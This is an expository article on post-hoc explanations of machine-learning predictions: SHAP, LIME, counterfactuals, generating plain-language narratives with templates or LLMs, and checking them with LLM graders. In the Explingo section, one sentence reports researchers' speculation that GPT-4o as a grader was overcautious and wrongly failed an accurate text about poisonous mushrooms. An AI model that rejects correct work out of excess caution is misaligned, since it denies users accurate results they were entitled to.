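# Explaining opaque machine-learning models in plain language to experts and lay readers

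## What is a post-hoc explanation in words?

Banks, hospitals and courts use machine-learning models to predict whether a borrower will repay, whether a patient will fall ill, or whether someone leaving prison will be arrested again. Many of these models consist of a thousand decision trees or millions of numerical parameters, and nobody can work out the reason for a single prediction by reading them. Such models are opaque, and much of the literature calls them black boxes.

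A post-hoc explanation is an account of a model's prediction, produced by a separate procedure after the model has made the prediction. It can be a chart, a table of numbers or a paragraph in ordinary language. *LLMs for Explainable AI* (Bilal, Ebert and Lin, 2025) gives an example of such a paragraph for a doctor: the model predicts that a patient will probably develop hypertension within five years because of high cholesterol, family history, age and weight, although the patient's blood pressure is normal today.

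Producing a text like this usually takes three steps. First, the model makes a prediction. Next, an explainer, a method for extracting information about that prediction from the model, produces numbers. Finally, a writer, now most often a large language model, turns the numbers into a connected text, or narrative, for a reader such as a doctor, a loan officer or a loan applicant.

### What explainers deliver

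In an invented loan case, a bank's model uses two features, income and debt, to predict the risk that an applicant will default. The bank refuses everyone whose predicted risk is above 40%. The model predicts a 70% risk for one applicant with a low income and high debts, so the bank refuses the loan. An explainer then runs the model on three altered versions of this applicant. To treat a feature as unknown, it fills in the average applicant's value.

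| Features known | Predicted risk of default |
|---|---|
| Neither | 20% |
| Income only | 30% |
| Debt only | 50% |
| Both | 70% |

Many narratives start from a feature attribution, a list that gives each feature a signed number for how far it raised or lowered the prediction. But a feature's effect depends on which features the model already has. For example, suppose income and debt together raise a prediction from 20% to 70%. Income adds 10 points if it comes first and 20 if it comes after debt, while debt adds 30 points if it comes first and 40 if it comes after income. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) proposed SHAP, which averages each feature's effect over the possible orders. Income gets (10 + 20)/2 = 15 points and debt gets (30 + 40)/2 = 35, which add up to the whole rise of 50 points.

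This average is the Shapley value, a rule from cooperative game theory. For any number of features it reads:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

Here *F* is the set of all features, *S* is any group of features without *i*, and *v(S)* is the prediction when only the features in *S* are known. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the features in which exactly those in *S* come before *i*. With two features, the fraction is always one half.

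Lundberg and Lee proved that Shapley values are the only attributions in the form of a sum with three properties: the numbers add up to the prediction, a missing feature gets zero, and a feature's number never falls when the model changes so that the feature contributes more. But the proof doesn't specify *v*. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a mathematical taxonomy of these methods, stresses that the solution is unique only once *v* is fixed, and that the choice matters. In the loan case, "income only" meant that debt took its average value. Another explainer might average over real applicants with the same low income. If those people tend to have high debts, the 30% would be higher, and the Shapley values could change even though the model and the applicant had not.

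Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, had taken a different route with LIME. It makes many altered copies of a case by switching features off at random, gets the model's prediction for every copy, gives more weight to copies close to the real case, and fits a simple linear model to the results. Formally, LIME looks for the simple model *g* that minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(f, g, \pi_x) + \Omega(g)$$

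where the first term measures how badly *g* imitates the opaque model *f* near the case *x*, the weights π define "near", and Ω penalises complexity, for instance by capping the number of features. The coefficients of *g* are the attribution. Suppose the real applicant gets a weight of 1 and each feature switched off halves it. Then a linear fit to the four loan predictions gives income about 17 points and debt about 37, and it puts the applicant's risk at 69% when the model's figure is 70%. Lundberg and Lee trace mismatches of this sort to LIME's settings, which its designers chose by rule of thumb. The gap is small here, but where explainers disagree more widely, whoever supplies the explanation can pick the one that suits them, as *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022) warns.

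A counterfactual explanation does without attribution. It names a small change to the input that would have changed the decision. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed it with the refused applicant in mind: you earn £30,000, and with £45,000 you would have got the loan. To find such a change, a search looks for an input *x′* that gets the wanted output *y′* and stays as close as possible to the real input *x*:

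$$\arg\min_{x'}\max_{\lambda}\;\lambda\,(f(x')-y')^2 + d(x,x')$$

The search raises λ until the output is close enough to the target. For the distance *d*, Wachter and colleagues suggest adding up the changes in all features, each divided by how much that feature typically varies, because this tends to alter only a few features. The choice of distance matters a good deal. When they used a plain squared distance on data about law students, the search returned fractional values for race. After they forced race to be 0 or 1, it returned a grade average of −1.6 for one student.

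For the refused applicant, the counterfactual is that with average debt the risk would have been 30%, and the bank would have granted the loan. (A search for the smallest change might stop earlier, where the risk crosses 40%.) Average income would not have been enough, since it leaves the risk at 50%. The applicant learns what to change, but not that 15 points of the risk came from income. Wachter and colleagues similarly warn that a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged does not show that race played no part.

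### Where the chain can break

The explainer may misdescribe the model. SHAP's 15 points for income blend a 10-point effect at average debt with a 20-point effect at high debt, and the two numbers it lists do not show that income matters more for people with high debt. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, found the same problem in data on Titanic passengers. Passengers with the same value of a feature had quite different SHAP values, and the plots did not show which other features caused the difference. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, describes a worse failure in tools that predict rearrest. Age and criminal record correlate with race in her datasets, so a simple rule based on race can reproduce a tool's predictions fairly well even if the tool never uses race. Telling a defendant that the tool made its prediction "because you are black"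 would then be false.

The text may misreport the explainer's output. The language model often works from a structured summary rather than a chart. In *An End-to-End Explainable AI Framework with Automated LLM-Based Natural Language Explanation Generation* (2026), the summary includes the model type, the prediction and a ranked list of the features with the highest SHAP values. The resulting text is fluent, but *On the Importance and Evaluation of Narrativity in Natural Language AI Explanations* (2026) describes such text as hard to control and prone to hallucination, meaning statements without a basis in the input. A loan narrative that named low income as the main reason would swap the 15 and the 35. One that added "high debts leave less money for repayments" would contain an assumption, a statement from general knowledge that may well be true but is not in the explainer's output.

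Readers may also misread a correct explanation. An applicant who learns that debt added 35 points to the predicted risk may conclude that average debt would have cut the risk by 35 points, to 35%. The model would actually have predicted 30%. A Shapley value averages a feature's contribution over all the orders in which features can be added, so it can differ from the effect of changing that feature alone.

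The usual terms for an explanation's quality describe different parts of this chain. Faithfulness to the explainer is how closely the text matches the explainer's output. Faithfulness to the model is how closely the text matches the model's behavior, including how the model behaves when the inputs change. A text that perfectly matches a bad explainer's output will not be faithful to the model. Intelligibility is how well a particular reader can understand the explanation and use it correctly. Plausibility is how convincing the reader finds the explanation, whether or not it is faithful.

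Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argued that plausibility and faithfulness should be treated separately. Their example is a judge who sees a prediction of reoffending and takes the accompanying explanation for the model's reasoning. An explanation that is plausible but unfaithful may be the worst outcome in this case. They also argued that people cannot judge faithfulness by reading an explanation, since anyone who could would already understand the model and not need one. Researchers therefore have to rely on indirect tests, which rest on different assumptions and give results that vary with the task and the model. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a recent thesis, still treats how to test faithfulness as an open question.

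### Who reads explanations, and why in words

A developer reads explanations to find faults, and a list of weights is enough for that. Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME to examine a classifier that distinguished posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy, and found that it relied on words like "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either topic.

A domain expert, such as a doctor or a loan officer, has to decide whether to accept a particular prediction. In another example from Ribeiro and colleagues, a model predicts flu, and the explanation lists sneezing and headache as evidence for it and the absence of fatigue as evidence against. The doctor can compare this with what she knows about flu. She may also have to justify her decision to the patient.

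The affected person did not choose the model and cannot overrule it. Wachter and colleagues say such a person may want to understand the decision, contest it, and learn what to change for next time. The refused applicant might find that the bank's debt figure is out of date and contest the decision, or find that the figure is right and that they should pay off debt before applying again. The law may also require the lender to explain its decision.

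A SHAP chart takes technical knowledge to interpret, so it serves neither the expert nor the applicant well. Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, thought that the people who understand the models best are badly placed to judge what helps a lay user, and drew on philosophy and psychology to describe how people explain things to each other. People ask why one thing happened and not another. For example, they might ask why a program labeled a picture a spider and not a beetle, and the answer is that the animal has eight legs, while beetles have six. They expect one or two causes, picked from a great many, and find causes more satisfying than probabilities. Explaining is also social, so the explainer starts from what the listener seems to believe, and the listener can ask further questions.

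A sentence can do all of this easily. "The bank refused you because of your high debts; with average debts you would have got the loan" contrasts two outcomes, picks one cause and leaves out the percentages, while a chart with a bar for every feature does none of these things. Language isn't required, though, as Miller says, and in his spider dialogue the program also highlights the legs in the picture.

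In an experiment by Martens and colleagues, which *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) summarises, general readers found narratives more convincing than the bare explainer output in 93% of cases for SHAP and 90% for counterfactuals. This result concerns the narratives' plausibility. Miller's account also suggests two likely problems. Picking one cause means leaving others out, and a SHAP value is not a cause of anything in the world, so a writer who wants to offer causes has to get them from another source.

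### Rudin's objection

Rudin thinks that using post-hoc explanations for high-stakes decisions is a mistake. An explanation that matched the model in every case would be equivalent to it, making the original unnecessary, so any simpler explanation must be wrong in some cases. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong for one person in ten, and readers cannot tell whether theirs is one of the wrong ones. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), a later survey, adds that explaining an opaque model lends it authority when people should be asking for a model they can understand.

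Rudin's alternative is to use models that are interpretable by design. COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to predict rearrest, uses more than 130 factors. If clerks mistype 1% of the entries, over half of the questionnaires will contain an error. On data from Broward County in Florida, a machine-learned list of three rules predicts about as well as COMPAS. It predicts arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. Rudin suggested a legal mandate that, for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody may deploy an opaque model where an interpretable one performs equally well.

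The effect of such a rule depends on how often its condition holds. Rudin calls the supposed trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth, at least for tables of meaningful features such as income, debt and age, and later evidence mostly supports her. Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2026), in *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-Off*, evaluated interpretable models that add up a separate curve for each feature. Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, regard that study's results as strong evidence against the trade-off. Koike compared additive models with a neural network and boosted trees on six datasets, without tuning any of the models. On four datasets, an additive model did at least as well as both opaque models. The best additive model was slightly worse on wine quality and clearly worse on bike rentals (an error of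 49 against 41). *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) cites sixteen pharmaceutical tasks where opaque models had a limited lead. For something like a loan model, it therefore seems fair to put the burden of proof on the lender who wants an opaque one.

Defenders of post-hoc explanations usually reply that an approximate explanation can still be useful. Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2025), in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, point out that human experts often cannot retrace how they reached a judgement either, yet people still rely on their explanations. They cite an experiment by Senoner and colleagues in which radiologists working with an AI system identified lung lesions 4.7 percentage points more accurately when they also saw highlighted image regions. In another experiment, by Wang and Yin, explanations helped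 users predict how a model's output would change with its input. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) concludes that researchers should refine and validate these methods and keep using them.

Wang and Yin's result is relevant to Rudin's point because a faithful explanation should let people predict what the model will do. The radiology result is weaker evidence than it seems, because false explanations can also improve people's decisions. Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate this with a hypothetical system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Its users would make better decisions because they would distrust the explanations that highlight punctuation, even though all the explanations would be false.

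Interpretable models don't make the texts unnecessary either. Jacovi and Goldberg warn that "inherently interpretable" is a claim somebody has to test, and Koike found that the curves of standard additive models are often too jagged for a practitioner to make sense of. A list of three rules needs almost no explanation, but a loan applicant would need someone to put Koike's own simplified model, with its fifteen contour maps, into words. The bank can read each contribution directly from such a model without an explainer, but the text can still misstate those contributions, and the applicant can still misunderstand the text.

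## How is a model's output turned into text?

A program can write the refused applicant's explanation without any language model. *Towards Harnessing Natural Language Generation to Explain Black-box Models* (Mariotti, Alonso and Gatt, 2020) sorts the methods for producing such texts into two families. With templates, a designer writes the sentences in advance and leaves blanks for names and numbers. With end-to-end generation, a trained model produces the whole text. Since 2020, the second family has grown to include large language models that need only a prompt and no special training.

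### Templates

A template system picks the facts to report, puts them in order, chooses words for them and assembles the sentences. In the loan case, suppose the bank's designer decides to report every feature that moved the prediction by at least 5 points, largest first. The designer also sets thresholds for the wording: below 10 points a feature changed the risk "slightly", from 10 to 30 "noticeably", and above 30 "strongly". A value counts as high or low if it lies above or below the average. SHAP gave 35 points to debt and 15 to income, so the program prints:

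> The model predicts a 70% risk that you will default. Your high debts raised this risk strongly. Your low income raised it noticeably.

Rules determine every word, so the same numbers always give the same text. But the thresholds discard information. An effect of 11 points gets the same adverb as one of 29 points, but a different adverb from one of 9. The bank's model doesn't determine where the thresholds should be, so the designer has to choose them. In a loan dialogue that Mariotti and colleagues imagine, the system tells an applicant that unemployment and having less than $50,000 increase the risk "significantly" when the risk rises from 60% to 80%, though another designer might reserve that word for a larger increase.

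*MorphoSHAP* (2026), a method for image classifiers, applies similar rules to shapes. It divides the image into blobs, adds up the Shapley values of all blobs with the same kind of shape, and describes each of the top kinds as large, medium or small, depending on how much of the image its biggest blob covers. In one example, three kinds of shape contribute 0.42, 0.18 and 0.09, and the program prints that a large complex structure, a medium rectangular one and a small circular one mainly support the prediction. The method uses rules instead of a language model to avoid hallucination. The printed sentence is correct, but a reader could easily think "large" refers to the size of the effect rather than the size of the shape.

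Forrest, Sripada and colleagues (2018), in *Towards making NLG a voice for interpretable Machine Learning*, built a template system that explains credit decisions. They trained a neural network on German credit data, ran LIME on one refused application, and turned the nine resulting numbers into a short text. The program goes through the features from most to least influential and sorts them into a single greatest contribution, "important" ones and "minor" ones. The applicant's overdrawn current account comes first, with 40% of "the whole decision", followed by having no known assets and very little in savings.

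That 40% is LIME's weight for the account divided by the sum of all nine weights, ignoring their signs. It is a share of LIME's linear approximation, and the network does not calculate such shares. Oddly, the output also shows that delayed payments in the applicant's credit history counted slightly in favour of granting the loan. The program reports this, whereas a human writer might have played it down to make the explanation seem sensible. Reporting it is useful because it may point to a fault in the network or in LIME. An error in a template appears in every letter the bank sends, but correcting one line fixes them all.

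Templates work for text classifiers too. *Saliency Map Verbalization* (2022) inserts the most influential words into template sentences that don't depend on the topic or the model. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) inserts the highest-ranked sentence, the highest-ranked words or both into a fixed template, which keeps the text close to the explainer's output. However, Mariotti and colleagues note that template sentences can sound unnatural and vary little.

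### Small models trained on expert descriptions

In *Natural Language Explanations for Machine Learning Classification Decisions*, Burton, Al Moubayed and Enshaei tried to get more natural text by training on examples. Eight computer scientists wrote descriptions of feature-attribution charts covering 40 datasets, ten kinds of model and four explainers, including SHAP and LIME. Only 469 of the 700 descriptions passed a manual check, so even experts often get such a chart wrong or leave out something important.

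The language model needs text as input, so a program flattens each chart into one string. The string holds the predicted class and its probability, the top features with their values, and lists of the positive, negative and least important features. The program also replaces real names with shuffled codes such as F4 and C2. This lets what the language model learns from a dataset about wine carry over to one about employees, and keeps the model from repeating memorized information about a feature. After the language model writes its text, the program puts the real names back.

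Burton and colleagues fine-tuned two fairly small language models, T5 and BART, on 328 of these pairs, and in some versions on ten copies of each pair with reshuffled codes. They checked BART's sentences for 30 test cases. Depending on the version, between 25% and 42% of the sentences contained an error or made no sense. Sentences about the predicted class went wrong 6–15% of the time. Sentences about groups that the text did not list in full, such as "all the remaining features", went wrong 49–91% of the time. In one case, a classifier had labelled a house as basic, and BART listed the yard among the strong reasons for that label, although the yard had counted against it.

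Automatic scores did not reveal this problem. Burton and colleagues used three standard similarity measures to compare the outputs with the experts' texts, and a plain template came last on all three. It scored badly because its text did not sound like the experts', even though it only rearranged correct input and so could not have made the mistake about the yard.

Expert texts are also expensive, and Burton and colleagues say their dataset was the largest they could afford. *MaNtLE* (Menon, Zaman and Srivastava, 2023) avoided this cost by training a generator on thousands of artificial classification tasks. Artificial data also worked for Burton and colleagues on the narrower task of answering questions about attribution lists. After training on 27,000 artificial cases, T5 answered 91% of direct questions correctly, though only 73% of those about the least important features.

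### Generators that learn from human justifications

The methods so far generate text from an explainer's output. In *Generating Visual Explanations*, Hendricks, Akata and colleagues (2016) generated text without an explainer. They distinguished introspection, which describes how a classifier reached its output (a certain filter responded strongly), from justification, which describes visible evidence that fits the output (this is a western grebe because it has red eyes). They chose justification because it seemed more useful to people who don't know how computer vision works.

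Their system learned from 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, each with five sentences by human describers. The generator receives image features from a bird classifier, together with the predicted species, and training pushes it towards two goals. The first is to reproduce the human sentences. The second is to mention details that identify the species, and for this a separate program reads the generated sentence without seeing the photograph and guesses the species. The training minimises

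$$L_R - \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\tilde w}\bigl[p(C \mid \tilde w)\bigr]$$

where *L_R* is the penalty for departing from the human sentences, *w̃* is a sentence from the generator, *p(C | w̃)* is the probability that the reading program gives to the correct species *C*, and λ sets the balance between the two goals.

The second goal made the sentences more specific. For a bronzed cowbird, a plain description system described a nearly all-black bird with a short bill, while the full system also mentioned the red eye that distinguishes the species. Two experienced bird watchers ranked five versions of the text for 91 images. The full system got the best average rank, with a modest lead over plain descriptions (2.78 against 3.11).

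Neither goal takes into account what the classifier relied on. The people who wrote the sentences were describing birds and, as Hendricks and colleagues stress, had not been asked to explain a classification. If the classifier recognised grebes mostly by the water around them, the generator could still mention the red eye, because people mention it and it helps to identify the species. Similarly, a generator trained on loan officers' old refusal letters would learn the reasons officers usually give.

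Hendricks and colleagues' own results show that the label can strongly shape the text. When they gave the generator a photograph of a cliff swallow with the label "painted bunting", a brightly coloured species, the sentence included colours that were not in the photograph. The reading program also identified the species from 59% of the full system's sentences but from only 22% of unseen human-written sentences. Training had rewarded the generator for this score, so it learned to include more species markers than people do.

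A follow-up, *Grounding Visual Explanations* (2018), extracts each attribute from the generated sentence and uses a second model to check whether the attribute is in the image. This could catch invented colours, but it could not show whether the classifier had used an attribute that is present.

### Prompting a large language model

Martens, Hinns and colleagues (2023), in *Tell Me a Story! Narrative-Driven XAI with Large Language Models*, went back to the explainer's output but used no training data. Their method, XAIstories, puts everything into a prompt for GPT-4. For tables of data, the prompt has the parts below, filled in here for the refused applicant.

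| Part of the prompt | Content in the loan case |
|---|---|
| Description of the dataset, its target and its features | Each row is a loan applicant with an income and debts; the target is default |
| Account of SHAP | A SHAP value is a feature's contribution; positive values raise the predicted risk |
| Prediction, and whether it was accurate | 70% risk of default, so the bank refuses |
| Instructions | Write a plausible, fluent story about why the model could have predicted this; use the largest absolute SHAP values; explain only the most important features; end with a summary; at most eight sentences |
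| Table with the value and SHAP value of every feature | Income: low, +15 points. Debt: high, +35 points |

A bank could not fill in the third row completely, because it can't know whether an applicant it turns away would have defaulted. With the rest, a language model might write:

> The model estimates this applicant's risk of default at 70%. High debts are the main reason and add 35 points, since large repayments leave little room for unexpected bills. A low income adds another 15 points. Together, these two factors led to the refusal.

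This invented text reads better than the template's, and its numbers are correct. The remark about unexpected bills is an assumption, which the instruction to write a plausible story encourages. The text also couldn't include the fact that average debts would have been enough to get the loan, because the prompt didn't contain that counterfactual.

Instructions don't guarantee a correct text either. In a loan example from Martens and colleagues, the table lists the applicant's housing as rented, but GPT-4 wrote that the applicant lives in their own house. It also described savings of less than 100 marks as "significant". Martens and colleagues published the first response they got for each example, so a user could have received these same mistakes.

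XAIstories also has a version for images, which starts from a counterfactual. A segmentation model divides the picture into labelled parts, such as "person" or "cloud". The program then blurs one part at a time and reruns the classifier. If the predicted class changes, the program fills in a fixed sentence with the original class, the blurred part and the new class. Another tool describes the whole picture in words, and GPT-4 turns that sentence and the description into a narrative.

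One of these pictures shows a lighthouse that a classifier labeled as a missile. Blurring the cloud changed the class, and GPT-4 suggested that the cloud might resemble the trail of a missile launch. The explainer's blurring test showed that the cloud mattered to the classification, but the missile trail is GPT-4's guess about why. Without the counterfactual, GPT-4 attributed the error to the lighthouse's long shape, an explanation that sounds just as reasonable but that no test supports.

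### What newer prompts contain

In *ContextualSHAP*, Dwiyanti, Wibisono and Nambo (2025) found that ChatGPT often gave inaccurate or misleading summaries when they gave it only SHAP output. Their software lets a developer add five things: readable names for the features, descriptions of what the values mean, background on the model's purpose, the output language, and whether the reader is an expert. It sends these to the language model with a table of SHAP values and an image of the SHAP plot. If the developer leaves out the names and descriptions, the language model has to guess, for instance, that "MedInc" stands for median income.

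They also added a "guard prompt" that includes a reminder that a statistical prediction is not a diagnosis. It also defines the symbols in the plot, because ChatGPT sometimes confused E[f(X)], the average prediction over the dataset, with f(x), the prediction for the individual case. In the loan example, this would mean confusing the 20% starting point with the applicant's 70%.

In their medical example, the model estimates a patient's risk of liver disease at 0.76, and the text discusses each of nine features. It links a high level of one enzyme to liver or bile duct problems, "possibly due to alcohol use". The dataset contains only laboratory results and demographic details, so the suggestion about alcohol must have come from general knowledge. A doctor would probably recognise it as a guess, but a patient might well be alarmed.

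He and Martens (2026), in *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives*, add each feature's average over the dataset to the SHAP table, so the language model has a basis for calling a value high or low. They ask for four features and at most ten sentences. *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (2026) describes a system that looks for money mules, which are bank accounts that criminals use to move stolen money. Its prompt states in words whether each feature raises or lowers the model's output, so the language model doesn't have to work this out from a plus or minus sign. Every warning in the text must name the features behind it, and people periodically review the narratives. MIT's *Enabling AI to explain its predictions in plain language* reports on researchers who put a few sample explanations into the prompt so that the output copies their style.

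The layout of the numbers matters too. *Saliency Map Verbalization* first gave a language model a list of words and a separate list of scores, and the model sometimes matched a word with the wrong score. It made this mistake less often when each word appeared next to its score.

More context does not help a language model meet a request that goes beyond that context. The energy-system prompt in *An End-to-End Explainable AI Framework with Automated LLM-Based Natural Language Explanation Generation* includes scores for how well the explainer imitates the model and how stable its output is. But it also has instructions to describe patterns "visible in the plot", although the language model receives only structured data, and to identify possible biases, which a ranked list of features can rarely show. A language model that follows these instructions will have to make something up or give a very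 general warning.

### Control, fluency and cost

| Route | Control over the text | Fluency | Main cost | Typical errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Templates | Complete | Stiff, repetitive | Writing rules for each use | Crude wording, the same slip in every text |
| Small fine-tuned models | Partial, through training data | Good | Hundreds of expert descriptions | False claims about groups of features |
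| Learning from human justifications | Weak link to the classifier | Good | Tens of thousands of human sentences | Typical features that are absent or that the classifier ignored |
| Prompted large language models | Partial, through instructions | Very good | A fee for each text, plus checking | Wrong order, sign or value; unsupported assumptions |

Prompting is cheap. Dwiyanti and colleagues report that each request takes about 15 seconds and costs about 1.7 cents, so explaining 100,000 loan decisions would cost around $1,700. Checking the results could cost far more. In a set of 100 narratives that He and Martens used as a starting point, 31 contained at least one feature with the wrong rank, sign or value, though they had chosen the worst of four runs to leave room for improvement. Mistakes in the order of importance were the most common, and wrong feature values were rare.

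Fluent wording can introduce an error. *On the Importance and Evaluation of Narrativity in Natural Language AI Explanations* presents one simplified credit decision both as a list and as a story. The model classifies the applicant as a good risk, although the requested amount pushes towards bad risk (+0.13). The applicant's age (−0.12), housing (−0.04) and sex (−0.03) and the loan's purpose (−0.03) push towards good risk. The list gives one feature per sentence and is tedious to read. In the story, the model "starts by looking at the requested credit amount", and the applicant's age then pulls the assessment back. The story is much easier to follow, but it adds a sequence that the SHAP values don't contain, because SHAP averages over all orders of the features.

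For a standard letter about a model with a few features, a template therefore seems safer. A language model is more useful when cases differ a lot or readers want to ask questions.

### What a short list of features leaves out

Real models often have many features, and most systems report only the largest attributions. The money-mule system passes on 10 of its 280 SHAP values, to provide enough context while keeping the prompt short enough for reliable output. Burton and colleagues' results support this trade-off, since all four versions of BART made fewer errors with a limit of 10 features than with 20. Forrest and colleagues reported attributions for all nine of their features and later concluded that this gave readers too much information.

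An explanation that lists only a few factors can leave out all the evidence on one side. In Forrest and colleagues' case, the three largest factors all count against the applicant, so a text limited to those three would omit the 19% of LIME's total weight that favoured granting the loan. XAIstories includes every feature in the prompt but restricts the story to the most important ones, and some lay readers in Martens and colleagues' survey complained that the stories covered too few features.

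The problem is worse in the credit example with +0.13 for the requested amount, where a text about the top two features could not explain the decision at all. Their values nearly cancel out and together point slightly towards bad risk (+0.01). The three smaller values, which add up to −0.10, shift the prediction to good risk. With a limit of four features, as in He and Martens' prompt, the text could also leave out sex, which anyone checking the model for discrimination would want to know about.

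The result also depends on how many columns the data use for a single fact. If the bank recorded the applicant's debts as a car loan, a credit card balance and an overdraft, SHAP might give each about 12 points. Income, with 15, would rank first, and a text that named only the top feature would omit debt. *MorphoSHAP* reduces this problem by adding up related blobs before ranking them. A bank could do the same with related columns.

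One way to measure the loss is to calculate the share of the total attribution, ignoring signs, that belongs to the features in the text. *NEURON* (2026), a clinical system that also draws on retrieved texts, reaches 94% on a measure of this kind. A text with a high share can still get the balance wrong. In the credit example, the top two features hold 71% of the total but point the wrong way. A sentence giving the net effect of the omitted features would correct this, and a program can calculate that effect before the language model writes the text.

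## Does the text match the explanation it was written from?

Suppose a bank's letter tells a loan applicant that low income was the main reason for a refusal, but the SHAP table it was written from lists debt first. The applicant cannot detect the error from the letter alone and never sees the table. The bank has the table, so it can check each letter against it before sending. This check tests whether the text is faithful to the explainer, but it assumes the SHAP values are correct and does not test how well they describe the model.

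A clerk could check a hundred letters this way, but not realistically a hundred thousand, so researchers have tried to automate the work. A second language model can compare the text with the table and grade it, or it can extract the claims from the text and leave the comparison to a program. Another option is to release the text only if it passes a few fixed rules.

### A language model as grader

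In *Explingo*, Zytek, Pido and colleagues (2024) built a system with two parts, both running on GPT-4o. A narrator turns a list of SHAP values into text, and a grader scores the text on four measures.

| Measure | What earns marks | Marks | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Every value and direction in the text matches the SHAP list | 0 or 1 | 4 |
| Completeness | The text covers all features, with their values and directions | 0, 1 or 2 | 2 |
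| Fluency | The style resembles sample texts that the user wrote | 0 to 4 | 1 |
| Conciseness | The text uses few words per feature | 0 to 4 | 1 |

With these weights, each of the four measures contributes at most 4 points, for a maximum total of 16. A program scores conciseness by counting words. If the user allows 15 words per feature, a text about two features gets 4 points at 30 words or fewer, 2 points at 45 words, and none at 60 or more. GPT-4o grades the other three measures five times, and the system averages the grades for each.

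To develop the accuracy prompt, Zytek and colleagues wrote 50 test texts, 34 of them accurate and 16 with a wrong value or direction. Their first prompt asked only how accurate the information was. With it, GPT-4o, the grader, marked texts as inaccurate when they had only left out some values, and it regularly missed a wrong direction when the numbers were right. They added an instruction for each problem, asked for step-by-step reasoning, and kept adjusting the prompt until the grades matched their own at least 95% of the time. The final version agreed with them on 48 of the 50 texts, passing one wrong text and failing one accurate one. But they had used the same texts to adjust the prompt, so the grader would probably do somewhat worse on new ones.

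Zytek and colleagues then used the grader to test the narrator on nine small datasets about house prices, students, mushrooms and malware in PDF files. With the basic prompt and no sample texts to imitate, all of the narrator's texts were graded accurate, but they scored only 2.5 out of 4 for fluency and 0.9 for conciseness. With five hand-written samples in the prompt, fluency rose to 3.6 and conciseness to 3.7, but only 78% of the texts were graded accurate. They suggest that more samples make the task more complicated, and that some of the samples may have been inaccurate.

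The grader may also have caused part of the drop. On one of the malware datasets, it gave every text zero for accuracy in the two settings with the highest totals. The hand-written samples for this dataset described files as "large", and the narrator did the same. The grader was given the file's size but not a typical size, so it couldn't check the word. Zytek and colleagues think this may explain the zeros. If the same thing happened with five samples, this dataset would account for 11 of the 22 percentage points. Giving the grader each feature's average would probably fix this.

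The grader's mistake on one of the mushroom datasets is harder to explain. It failed a text that correctly described the lack of odor and the broad gills as signs that a mushroom was more likely to be poisonous, matching their SHAP values of +0.15 and +0.06. Zytek and colleagues speculate that GPT-4o was overcautious because mistakes about poisonous mushrooms are dangerous.

A bank that always sent the text with the highest total score could choose a false text over an accurate one. The accurate but wordy texts from the basic prompt averaged 11.3 points out of 16. A short, complete text in the right style that reverses the direction of one feature's effect loses the 4 points for accuracy but can still get 12. It would be safer to reject every inaccurate text and use the other measures to choose among the rest. Zytek and colleagues propose using the grader as a filter, so that a reader gets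 the ordinary chart whenever a text scores too low. Writing and grading a text costs 0.38 cents, so this would be cheap for a bank.

### How well do graders agree with people?

A better test uses errors a language model makes on its own. In *A Two-Stage LLM Framework for Accessible and Verified XAI Explanations*, Mermigkis, Metaxakis and colleagues (2026) had one model write texts from the output of five explanation methods, including SHAP and LIME, and another accept or reject them. The researchers also labelled the texts by hand. Of 940 texts by gpt-oss-20b, a small open model, 209 contained errors.

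| Verifier | Wrong texts accepted (of 209) | Correct texts rejected (of 731) | Agreement with human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 30B | 27 | 18 | 95.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 200 | 23 | 76.3% |
| None: every text goes out | 209 | 0 | 77.8% |

The agreement rate alone is misleading. DeepSeek-R1 agreed with the labels about three quarters of the time, but it accepted almost every wrong text, and accepting every text without a check would have given a slightly higher rate. Qwen3 did help, since fewer than 4% of the texts it accepted were wrong, compared with 22% before the check. Yet it was the worst of the study's three models at writing the texts, with errors in 41% of its own. A bank therefore shouldn't assume that the best model for writing explanations is also the best for checking them.

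Other recent results are similar when the grader only has to compare a text with an explainer's output. In *SimXAI* (2026), which tests systems that answer users' questions about a prediction, a model grader and human annotators agreed about 90% of the time on whether a reply matched the explainer's output. They agreed only 77% of the time on whether a question about heart-rate predictions depended on the earlier conversation. *XAI-Arena* (2026) notes that studies in other fields report moderate to strong correlations between model graders' judgments and human ones, and that the results depend on the prompt's wording and the model.

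Agreement is much lower when the grader needs expert judgment. *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (2026) covers explanations of predicted outcomes at the European Court of Human Rights. Language models judged whether the passages in an explanation were sufficient, and their agreement with a legal expert was at best fair (a kappa, or agreement beyond chance, of 0.2 to 0.4). This figure is unreliable because it comes from only 30 documents.

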